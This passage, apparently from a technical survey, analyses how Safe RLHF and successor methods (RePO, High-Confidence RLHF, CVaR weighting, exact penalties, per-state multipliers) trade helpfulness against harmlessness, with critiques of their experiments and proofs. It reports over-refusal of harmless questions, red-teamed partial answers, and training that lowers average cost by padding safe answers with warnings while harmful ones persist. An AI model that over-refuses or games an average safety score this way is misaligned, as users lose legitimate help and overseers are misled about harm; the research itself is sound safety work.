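On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point lead corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and a 238-point lead to about 80%. Measured helpfulness therefore didn't fall as safety improved.

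Costs fell in the first round, and harmful answers became even rarer in the second. In the third, most answers remained harmless and the main change was higher reward. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier, because the model was by then safe enough for training to focus on other things. Prioritizing safety only up to a limit would produce the same pattern. However, the third round also used new data, trained for four passes over the prompts instead of three, and gave the example answers half as much weight.

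The red-teaming also found answers that were only partly helpful and only partly safe. When someone asked Beaver-v1 about the ideal murder weapon, it declined, discussed which weapons would be suitable, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues describe such answers as an intermediate state that occurs while helpfulness and harmlessness are both improving. At a moderate multiplier, a partial answer can score better than a plain refusal if the extra information adds more reward than weighted cost.

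### The comparison with seven fixed weights

To test whether a learned multiplier was necessary, Dai and colleagues also trained models to maximise R − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but both models improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

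Dai and colleagues also plot λ and the moving average of the cost during the first round. They use the plot to show that λ falls once the policy meets the limit, which avoids training too hard on harmlessness. The plot confirms that the multiplier responds in the intended direction, but only in the mildest of the three settings, with a limit of 0 and α at 0.01. The stricter limit and faster learning rate of the later rounds would have been a harder test of stability.

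The experiment shows that the learned multiplier did better than seven widely spaced fixed weights and that a badly chosen weight can do considerable damage. It is weaker evidence that adjusting the weight during training helps in itself, because the best weight could easily lie between two of those tested, such as 2 and 5, and a fixed weight there might have done as well. A direct test would train a new model with λ fixed at the value where it settled. Spoor and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated robots and found no consistent winner.

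The drift penalty may also have differed between the fixed-weight runs and Safe RLHF. If the fixed-weight runs used R − νC as written, with the same β and no division, their drift penalty would have matched Safe RLHF's at a weight of 1 but been about 50 times weaker relative to cost at a weight of 100. The poor results at high weights could then be partly due to drift rather than the balance between reward and cost.

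The whole procedure produced the fall from 53.08% to 2.45%. Between rounds, the researchers changed the prompts, the preference data, both scoring models, the limit and the multiplier's settings. They also replaced the reference model with the previous round's policy, so the total drift over three rounds could exceed what the penalty would allow in any one round. Red-teaming alone might have removed many of the remaining harmful answers, and Dai and colleagues say that it helped. A three-round run with a good fixed weight and the same new data would have separated the multiplier's effect from the others. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so the final model had trained on attacks similar to some of those in the test.

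Another experiment tests the effect of labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers took the answers from the first round, collected a single overall preference for each pair and ran ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This supports using two separate signals, though a fixed weight could also combine them in place of a learned multiplier.

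### Results on newer models

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built on the released code to run Safe RLHF on three newer models as a baseline for their own method. They also ran Reward Soup, which trains one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their weights. Reward Soup also uses PPO but has no multiplier, so it is a useful control.

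| Model | Method | Reward | Cost | Helpfulness according to GPT-4o (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 0.94 | −5.04 | 5.36 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Reward Soup | 0.46 | −4.76 | 5.55 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 1.58 | −5.44 | 5.94 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reward Soup | 1.81 | −5.57 | 5.81 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | −3.69 | −1.69 | 3.40 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward Soup | −1.81 | −2.90 | 4.90 |

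On the two LLaMA models, Safe RLHF worked about as well as Reward Soup. It improved on the 3B model's starting reward of 0.25 and starting cost of 2.27. The final costs on both models are far below the limits of 0 and −3 that Dai and colleagues used. Training may therefore have been more cautious than necessary, although the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

Mistral-7B did badly with both methods and worse with Safe RLHF, which left it with a lower reward and a higher cost than Reward Soup did. If the multiplier had only been too high or too low, either the cost or the reward should have been better, so something else in training probably went wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and another random seed might have given a different one.

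Liang and colleagues also gave the trained models 817 harmless questions and had GPT-4o rate how much each answer refused, from 0 to 1. Safe RLHF averaged 0.212 and Reward Soup 0.189, while two methods that learn directly from preference data without reinforcement learning averaged about 0.07. Liang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning optimises the harmlessness score too hard. The learned multiplier can't be the main cause of the refusals, since Reward Soup scored nearly as high without one.

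Wachi and colleagues had made similar criticisms a year earlier. They call Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because it trains two scoring models and then adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. They also say it often produces exaggerated safety behaviour, meaning harmless but unhelpful answers. Their method trains for reward and safety one after the other, and it improved Alpaca-7B more than Safe RLHF did on both. This comparison doesn't show that the multiplier caused Safe RLHF's weaker result.

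### Errors in the cost model

Much of the criticism in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) concerns the cost model. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model gave this response a cost of 0.80, where a positive cost indicates harm. It gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help someone obtain government data and called the plan dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning.

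Such errors affect the multiplier as well as the policy. If the cost model scores many safe answers above zero, the measured violation rises and λ rises with it. Training then puts more weight on a signal that penalises some refusals for the words they contain. The multiplier can't correct the cost model's errors, just as it can't correct the biased critics in the robot tasks.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the training loss itself causes the errors. They reason that k answers to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so with five answers the ten comparisons could outweigh the five labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both safety labels in every pair. Five answers therefore produce 20 label terms and ten comparisons, and the ratio stays two to one however many answers there are. The misjudged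 examples are therefore better evidence against the cost model than the counting argument.

Finally, they object that updating the multiplier makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training, the last-iterate problem from the two-variable example. They replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when cost exceeds the limit. The penalty still acts on the average cost over all answers, because they expect that enforcing the limit on each answer separately would make training brittle.

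## When an average limit lets individual harmful answers through

Suppose a language model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10. On the Safe RLHF scale, a cost of 10 means near-certain harm. But the average cost is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of zero, and the multiplier falls.

The harmful answer is still penalized, because its score is its reward minus 10λ. But this penalty shrinks as λ falls, and λ keeps falling while the average is below zero. When λ is positive, training can also lower the average without changing the harmful answer. Moving the nine safe answers from −2 to −3 lowers it by 0.9, as much as moving the harmful one from 10 to 1. Both changes have the same effect on the Lagrangian's penalty term, and adding warnings to answers that are already safe may be easier.

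If the cost model scores safe answers at −2 and harmful ones at 10, an average limit of zero allows up to one in six answers to be harmful. If training lowers the score of safe answers to −10, up to half of all answers can be harmful. Even the stricter limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF would then allow up to 35%.

The robot tasks have a milder version of this problem. Their costs can't be negative, so a safe episode can offset at most the limit itself. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average is 10, well within a limit of 25. They also ran trained policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each, on three navigation tasks with that limit. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 110 and 455. Most of these policies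 also exceeded the limit on average, so an ordinary test of average cost would have caught them. The clearest case of hidden harm was Constrained Policy Optimization on PointGoal1, with an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth.

### Counting only the harmful answers

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, aims to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero.

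In an experiment designed to show the problem, Alpaca-7B was trained on prompts for which its average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF made it no safer. In a wider set of runs, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with only a few under RePO.

RePO replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), which is never negative. Every answer is therefore safe exactly when the average of max(C, 0) is zero. Leaving out the drift penalty, the objective is

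average of R − λ × average of max(C, 0).

In the example with ten answers, the second average is 1.0. The nine safe answers contribute nothing, so extra caution in them can't offset the harmful one. The weight λ follows the rule

new λ = min(λ + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max),

and never falls. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.1 and kept λ between 1 and 15. If every batch looked like the ten answers, λ would rise by 0.1 per update and go from 1 to the cap in 140 updates. The basic multiplier update with the same learning rate would lower λ by 0.08 each time.

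Peng and colleagues point out that λ is no longer a Lagrange multiplier. No policy can bring the average of max(C, 0) below zero, so the problem is not strictly feasible, and the usual duality results may not hold. Without a cap, λ would rise as long as any answer scored above zero.

PPO compares each answer's cost with the policy's usual cost, so it can favour a harmful answer that is less harmful than usual. RePO instead uses the cost model's scores to split each batch into safe and unsafe answers. Safe answers contribute only their reward to the update, while unsafe ones contribute (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). At λ = 15, reward has about 6% of the weight on unsafe answers. Leaving cost out of the update for safe answers also removes the incentive to add needless warnings.

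The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. The cost model judged answers to the Safe RLHF test prompts, while GPT-4o judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
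| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Stepwise | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, almost a quarter of answers were unsafe even though the average cost was far below zero, because safe answers offset the unsafe ones. RePO had the highest share of safe answers on both models without losing reward.

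Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the max(C, 0) step alone, but the compared models differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, they used the released Safe RLHF model instead of training their own. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO's policy had a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF, and RePO scaled the reward part of its updates down to a twentieth. RePO's average cost was also lower on both models, so it did more than spread the same amount of safety more evenly.

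RePO prioritises safety in each answer only up to a limit, so costs of −2 and −10 are treated the same, while any positive cost counts against an answer. As λ rises, it takes more reward to make up for a given positive cost, which moves training towards a strict priority on removing harmful answers. The cap on λ prevents training from reaching that strict priority. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards were ten times larger, a λ of 15 would have the effect of 1.5. And because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, the average of max(C, 0) can approach zero but not reach it.

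### Requiring confidence in the average

A measured average can also meet the limit by chance when the true average exceeds it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with High-Confidence RLHF, which requires the true average cost to meet the limit with a stated probability, such as 90%.

During training, a learned multiplier enforces a stricter constraint:

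average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit,

where K depends on the required confidence and the sample sizes. The trained model then answers prompts held back for a final test. Student's t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost, and if the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The ten answers from the example would fail this test, because their standard deviation of 3.8 puts the 90% upper bound at 0.86. But 1,000 answers in the same proportions would pass, even though 100 of them are harmful, because the larger sample makes the average more certain and lowers the upper bound to −0.65.

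The training constraint is more demanding. With batches of 128 answers and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, so the example's average plus the margin is about 1.0 and λ rises. But the policy can still comply by moving its safe answers from −2 to −4 and leaving the harmful tenth at 10. This raises the standard deviation to 4.2 but lowers the total to about −0.5.

The guarantee assumes that the test average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that new phrasings or attacks could weaken it. The guarantee also defines harm by the cost model's score. This is a serious weakness here because they trained the cost model on rankings alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so the score's zero point is arbitrary.

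In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, no returned model had an average cost above zero on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, the rate the experiment allowed. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether that test catches bad models. In a separate comparison on Llama3.2-3B, with one run per setting, High-Confidence RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Giving Safe RLHF a stricter limit than required might have closed that gap.

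A model that fails the final safety test is rejected, however high its reward. But the test applies to the model's average safety, so the method makes that average more reliable without prioritizing the safety of each answer.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the full distribution of a policy's costs with the reference model's. The policy is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if, when each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the policy's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position. A policy with a lower average cost therefore fails this test if its worst answers have higher costs than the reference model's worst answers.

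This condition is hard to train on directly, so they instead measure the improvement at each position, count any deterioration as zero, and require the average to be at least κ. A learned multiplier enforces this requirement.

The substitute can be more lenient than an ordinary limit on the average. Suppose the reference model has nine answers at a cost of 1 and one at 6, and the new policy again has nine at −2 and one at 10. The nine lower costs each fall by 3, which averages to 2.7 over all ten answers. The worst answer's cost rises by 4, but this counts as zero. The policy therefore passes with κ = 2.5, although its average cost has fallen by only 2.3. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires such increases to disappear, and they expect this to happen near the end of training. When it does, the unweighted version reduces to a limit on the average.

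Weights can make the method focus on the worst answers. One choice of weights, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the costs in the tail. If all the weight is on the worst tenth of answers, their average cost does not improve in the example, so the multiplier rises.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and three random seeds each, using κ = 10. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% for the unweighted version and 97% for CVaR. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but lower costs in the tail, which confirms that average and tail costs can move in opposite directions. It also scored lower on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. This difference is small compared with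 the variation between seeds.

Adding a constant to every cost does not change the training constraint, because it shifts both models' costs equally. The constraint therefore does not rely on the arbitrary zero in High-Confidence RLHF, although the reported shares of safe answers still depend on where zero is set.

Limits on the cost of the worst episodes can be hard to meet. Tetteh and Fleming tried several stricter constraints in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, including a multiplier driven by the costs of the worst recent episodes. On PointGoal1, reward fell almost to zero while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, even an ordinary multiplier with a lower cost limit controlled the worst episodes' costs without reward collapsing. They suggest that these costs can be controlled when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are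 both safe and rewarding. For a language model, a refusal is usually safe but may earn little reward.

The weights change which costs are averaged during training, but safety still has priority only up to a limit, and milder answers within the tail can offset very harmful ones.

### Penalties that are exact at a finite weight

The remaining alternative replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Such a penalty is called exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem. In the two-variable example with curvature, the reward is x − 0.1x², the cost is x, the limit is 1 and the optimal multiplier is 0.8. The table gives the best x under three kinds of penalty.

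| Weight w | wx | w × max(0, x − 1) | (w/2) × max(0, x − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.89 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −5 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 10 | −45 | 1 | 1.08 |

The ordinary penalty in the second column reaches the limit only at a weight of exactly 0.8 and leads to far too much caution at higher weights. The squared penalty approaches the limit but never reaches it. The penalty in the third column is exact at any weight of 0.8 or more, because its slope jumps from zero to w at the limit. Just above the limit, increasing x adds slightly less than 0.8 per unit to the reward and at least 0.8 per unit to the penalty. Just below the limit, no penalty applies, so there is no reason to be more cautious.

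*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for the constrained problem behind each policy update, in which any weight above the optimal multiplier is enough. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and setting the weight very high is risky because each update relies on data from the previous policy, and the resulting error bound grows in proportion to the weight. *CSPO* adds that exactness requires further regularity conditions. RePO's limit on every answer is not strictly feasible, so a finite weight may not be enough to enforce it.

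An exact penalty gives priority to meeting a limit only if its weight is high enough. Multiplying the rewards in the example by ten raises the required weight from 0.8 to 8. With a weight of 2, the penalty is then an ordinary trade-off against reward, and the best x is 4, four times the limit.

### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

Certifiable Safe RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, uses a penalty of this kind:

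average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit).

RePO takes the positive part of each cost and then averages, while Certifiable Safe RLHF averages the costs first and then takes the positive part. For the ten answers, RePO's measure is 1.0 and Certifiable Safe RLHF's is zero. Once the average cost is within the limit, Certifiable Safe RLHF applies no penalty, even to the harmful answer. Safe RLHF would still discourage that answer as long as its multiplier was positive. With the same cost model, Certifiable Safe RLHF therefore gives less protection against safe answers offsetting harmful ones.

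The new cost model partly corrects this, because its scores run only from 0 to 1. If harmful answers score 1 and safe ones score 0, the average is the share of harmful answers. A limit of 0.05 then allows at most 5% of answers to be harmful, however cautious the others are.

Pandit and colleagues' central theorem is that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value the reward can take. They argue that if the best policy exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalty would be more than R_max and its total score would be negative. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty and, they argue, scores at least zero, so the first policy couldn't be the best. But the policy within the limit can also have a negative score, because the theorem allows rewards down to −R_max. Doubling the required λ to 2R_max/ε repairs the proof. The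 theorem also leaves out the drift penalty used in training and assumes that training finds the best policy, which PPO doesn't guarantee.

In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R_max. If R_max were 10, a λ of 30 would limit the violation to 0.33, or to 0.67 under the corrected bound. Both are large on a scale from 0 to 1. In their test with λ = 30, the cost model placed every answer in the safe region, but many answers became much less helpful. Once the weight of an exact penalty is above the threshold, raising it further shouldn't cause such a loss. Either the lower weights were still below the threshold, or training didn't reach the optimum.

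The certificate covers the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. On 1,000 prompts, the cost model passed 898 of the trained model's answers, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe, or about 6%. Even a perfect guarantee about the scores wouldn't rule out these answers. Pandit and colleagues trained the cost model on only 2,500 examples and acknowledge that these can't cover every kind of unsafe prompt.

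Human evaluators compared responses to 1,172 prompts and judged their model's response more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. But they changed both the cost model and the objective, and left separating the two effects to future work.

They also offer a stricter procedure for use after training. The model writes several candidate answers, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

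reward − λ × max(0, cost − limit).

Here the penalty applies to each answer, so a safe answer can't offset a harmful one. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε, though the proof has the same gap for negative rewards. With ten candidates, over 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. This comes close to giving safety priority up to the limit for every answer, but it also depends on the cost model. A harmful candidate that the model scores below the limit incurs no penalty, and the program will choose it if it has the highest reward.

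## When the limit cannot be met and the multiplier keeps growing

Suppose that the limit is 25 but no policy within reach of training has a cost below 30. Every violation is then at least 5, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the basic update adds at least 0.05 to the multiplier each time. Starting from 0, the multiplier is at least 50 after 1,000 updates and at least 100 after 2,000. In general, if every reachable policy breaks the limit by at least v, then

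λ after K updates ≥ λ at the start + Kηv,

and the right-hand side grows without end. (The logarithmic update in Safe RLHF, which accelerates, can run away within a few dozen steps.)

The Lagrangian has no saddle point in this case. If R is the highest reward that any policy can earn, the best value of the Lagrangian at λ is at most R − λv. This bound falls without limit as λ increases, so no multiplier minimises the best value.

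The multiplier grows in the same way when a policy that meets the limit exists but training hasn't found it yet, because the update depends only on the measured violation. The multiplier stops growing once training finds such a policy, but by then it may be very large.

### How strict feasibility bounds the multiplier

If some policy's cost is strictly below the limit, the optimal multiplier is finite, and the bound given earlier for Safe RLHF follows from a short argument. For any such policy, let R_s be its reward and s its slack, which is the limit minus its cost. Let R* be the best reward within the limit.

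1. At the optimal multiplier λ*, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is R*, because the constrained problem and its best-weighted version have the same optimal value.
2. The safe policy's own value is R_s + λ*s, which can't be more than the highest value.
3. Therefore R_s + λ*s ≤ R*, which gives λ* ≤ (R* − R_s)/s.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) derives the bound in this form. In the earlier table of four policies, C is the best policy within the limit of 25, with a reward of 40. Policy A has a reward of 10 and a slack of 25, so λ* is at most 30/25 = 1.2. Policy B has a reward of 30 and a slack of 15, which gives a tighter bound of 10/15, or about 0.67. That bound equals the top of the range of multipliers for which C is best.

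R* is unknown before training, but any upper bound on it can be used instead, as *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out. One such bound is the reward of the best policy without a limit. In the table that reward is 45, so policy B gives a bound of (45 − 30)/15 = 1 on the multiplier. With several limits, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers if a single policy has slack under every limit. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds this sum by 1 divided by the slack, which follows if total rewards lie between 0 and 1. A slack of 0.05 under every limit then keeps the sum at or below 20.

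*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls strict feasibility a mild assumption, because designers usually know of some policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The assumption is reasonable for a limit of 25 unsafe steps when a robot can stand still. It is false for a limit of zero when costs can't be negative, because no policy can then have a cost below the limit. Designers often want a limit of zero, for example when drones must never collide.

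### Limits close to zero

Suppose the best reward available at cost C is √C. The optimal multiplier at a limit d is the slope of this curve at d, 1/(2√d). The last column gives the bound from the previous argument, using a policy with zero cost and zero reward.

| Limit | Optimal multiplier | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | none | none |

The curve is steepest at zero cost, so the first small amount of cost adds a lot of reward per unit. For a fixed λ, the best policy has a cost of 1/(4λ²), which is never zero. If the limit is zero, the multiplier therefore never stops rising, even though a policy with no cost exists. It rises more and more slowly because the violation shrinks. If the policy is always the best one for the current λ and the learning rate is 0.01, λ takes about 17,000 updates to reach 5 and about 17 million to reach 50.

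Now suppose that the best reward at cost C is 2C. The slope is 2 everywhere, so a multiplier of 2 is enough at every limit, including zero. At exactly 2, all costs give the same score, and anything higher makes a cost of zero the best choice. With a limit of zero, the multiplier rises slightly past 2, the cost drops to zero and the updates stop. A limit that isn't strictly feasible can therefore have a finite multiplier. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, every limit that some policy can meet has a finite multiplier, because the curve of best reward against cost consists of finitely many straight pieces. That multiplier can still be very large if one of the pieces is very steep.

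### What a large multiplier does to training

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) and *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) point out that when the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, the multiplier never falls, as in RePO. Because a large multiplier makes the policy's updates larger, a single unsafe episode late in training can then change the policy drastically.

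Dividing each update by 1 + λ prevents this, but the weight on reward still shrinks towards zero. Roy, Girgis and colleagues dealt with both problems while training video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one task, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. With only the first two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations of hand-picked weights produced a good policy that met them, and with all three, none of 343 did.

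Learned multipliers had their own difficulty. When a required behaviour took a long time to discover, its multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Roy and colleagues therefore made the weights on reward and on all the costs add up to 1. For a single cost, their formula is

λ = e^z/(e^a + e^z), with a weight of 1 − λ on reward,

where z is the number that training adjusts and a is a constant. With a = 0, reward has half the weight at z = 0 and only 0.7% at z = 5. This prevented the collapse, but it left little incentive to improve at the main task while training was still looking for a policy that met all the requirements. They addressed this by adding a required success rate at the main task, with its own multiplier.

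The accumulated multiplier continues to cause problems after the limit becomes attainable. In the first example, the multiplier reached 100 after 2,000 updates. If the robot then learns a movement that makes the limit of 25 attainable, and the optimal multiplier is now 0.40, the penalty is 250 times too large. The policy gives up as much as 100 units of reward to avoid one unsafe step. If the policy's cost falls to 15, each update lowers λ by only 0.10, and λ takes 996 updates to return to 0.40. Even with a cost of zero, it would take almost 400 updates.

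Control engineers call this problem integral windup. It lasts so long because the breaches added up to 10,000 units of cost and, by the accounting identity, the policy has to stay below the limit by almost that much in total before the multiplier returns to normal. If the limit is zero, the policy can never go below it, so the excess penalty is permanent.

The two papers on the epigraph form don't use a multiplier. They set a target for reward and train the policy to minimise whichever is larger, the worst violation or the shortfall from the target. A separate search then finds the highest target for which neither is positive. Because the target is added to the objective instead of multiplying part of it, a higher target doesn't enlarge the gradient. The target is also easier to interpret than a multiplier because it is in units of reward. In eight simulated tasks with several robots, the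 method of Zhang, So and colleagues was as safe as the most conservative alternatives and performed as well as the riskiest, using the same settings for every task.

### What a cap changes

The simplest remedy is to cap the multiplier. In the last example, a cap of 5 would shorten the recovery from 996 updates to 46. The cap has to apply to the value stored between updates. In a PID controller, for instance, that is the running total, which would keep growing if only the output were capped.

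But once the multiplier reaches its cap, training trades reward against cost at a fixed rate, as it does with the cap in the Safe RLHF script. An uncapped multiplier would keep rising until it outweighed any fixed gain in reward.

Suppose the limit is 25 and only two policies are reachable. Policy E has a cost of 30 and a reward of 5, and F has a cost of 31 and a reward of 20. Both exceed the limit, so E ranks higher under a priority up to a limit. Without a cap, training switches to E once λ passes 15. With a cap of 10, it never switches, because F's extra unsafe step adds at most 10 to the penalty, while F's reward is 15 higher. A cap of 20 gives the right ranking, but only at this scale of rewards. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, F's reward is 150 higher than E's and training prefers F again.

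A cap on the multiplier can also prevent training from meeting an attainable limit. With the √C curve, a limit of 0.0001 and a cap of 5, the cost settles at 0.01, a hundred times the limit. Setting the cap at the optimal multiplier, λ*, isn't quite enough, because policies that break the limit may then tie with the best permitted one. With a multiplier of 2λ*, every unit of violation lowers the score by at least λ* relative to the best permitted policy. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning* uses a factor of two in this way to bound violations.

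### One multiplier for every state

In many tasks, whether a limit can be met depends on where the system starts. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from a speed of 20 metres per second. It can avoid an obstacle 50 metres ahead, but no policy can avoid one 30 metres ahead. An average limit with one multiplier doesn't distinguish between these situations.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar braking task to motivate a method that gives every state its own multiplier. Since there are infinitely many states, the method trains a neural network to output λ(s) for each state s. The basic update then applies state by state, using the predicted cost from that state onwards. The multiplier falls towards zero where the predicted cost is below the limit and rises without bound where every policy exceeds the limit, so the multiplier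 also serves as a measure of feasibility.

| Multiplier | Predicted cost under the best policy | State |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Below the limit | Safe with room to spare |
| Positive and finite | At the limit | Borderline |
| Unbounded | Above the limit | Infeasible |

The predicted cost alone isn't enough to tell whether the limit can be met, because a cost above the limit may only mean that the policy isn't good enough yet. The multiplier helps because it keeps growing only where the breach persists.

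In practice, a program needs a finite threshold in place of infinity. Ma and colleagues used the average size of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient, which came to 2 in their Safety Gym tasks. This test is crude. On the √C curve, a limit of 0.01 is attainable but needs a multiplier of 5, so a threshold of 2 would misclassify it as infeasible. A state that is truly infeasible can also have a multiplier below 2 if the agent has rarely visited it during training.

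In one test episode, a moving block came close to the robot and the multiplier rose above 2. The robot turned round and waited. Once the block had moved away, the multiplier dropped quickly, and near the goal it was zero. It dropped because the robot had moved to a state with a lower multiplier. A single multiplier for all states would have stayed the same throughout the episode, because it no longer changes after training.

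The table gives results on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10% unsafe steps. An episode counts as dangerous if it exceeded that limit.

| Task | Method | Reward | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| PointButton | TRPO, one multiplier | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| PointButton | PPO, one multiplier | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
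| CarGoal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| CarGoal | TRPO, one multiplier | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| CarGoal | PPO, one multiplier | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

The drop in dangerous episodes is large, but Feasible Actor-Critic also had far fewer unsafe steps on average. Giving the other methods a stricter limit, such as 6%, would probably have produced some of the same improvement. The training algorithms also differ, because Feasible Actor-Critic learns from stored experience while TRPO and PPO don't.

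On three walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5, Feasible Actor-Critic kept the average speed between 1.30 and 1.48 and earned the highest reward on all three. Ma and colleagues also state a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the best reward with a limit at every state is at least as high as with a limit on the average. When every starting state is feasible, this can be true only if the two rewards are equal. They prove that a policy that keeps the limit from every starting state also keeps it on average, so the stricter problem can't have a higher optimum. The lower rewards in the table are to be expected.

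Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated. They reduced the oscillation by delaying that network's training until the predicted cost was close to the limit, and by updating it a third as often as the policy. The delay also keeps the multipliers from growing too large while the policy is still untrained.

### Reachability Constrained RL and its cap

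A predicted total cost can be low despite a brief but serious danger. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the worst violation at any future moment. The function h(s) is positive when state s is unsafe, such as when a drone is outside its permitted altitudes. The safety value V_h(s) is the highest h that the policy will reach from state s onwards, so the policy stays safe throughout if V_h(s) is zero or less.

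They define the goal according to whether the starting state is feasible, meaning that some policy can stay safe from it. If it is feasible, the trained policy should earn as much reward as it can while staying safe. If not, the policy should make V_h as small as possible and ignore reward.

Training can't apply this definition directly, because nobody knows in advance which states are feasible. Yu and colleagues therefore train the policy on all starting states to maximise

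average of (reward from s − λ(s)V_h(s)),

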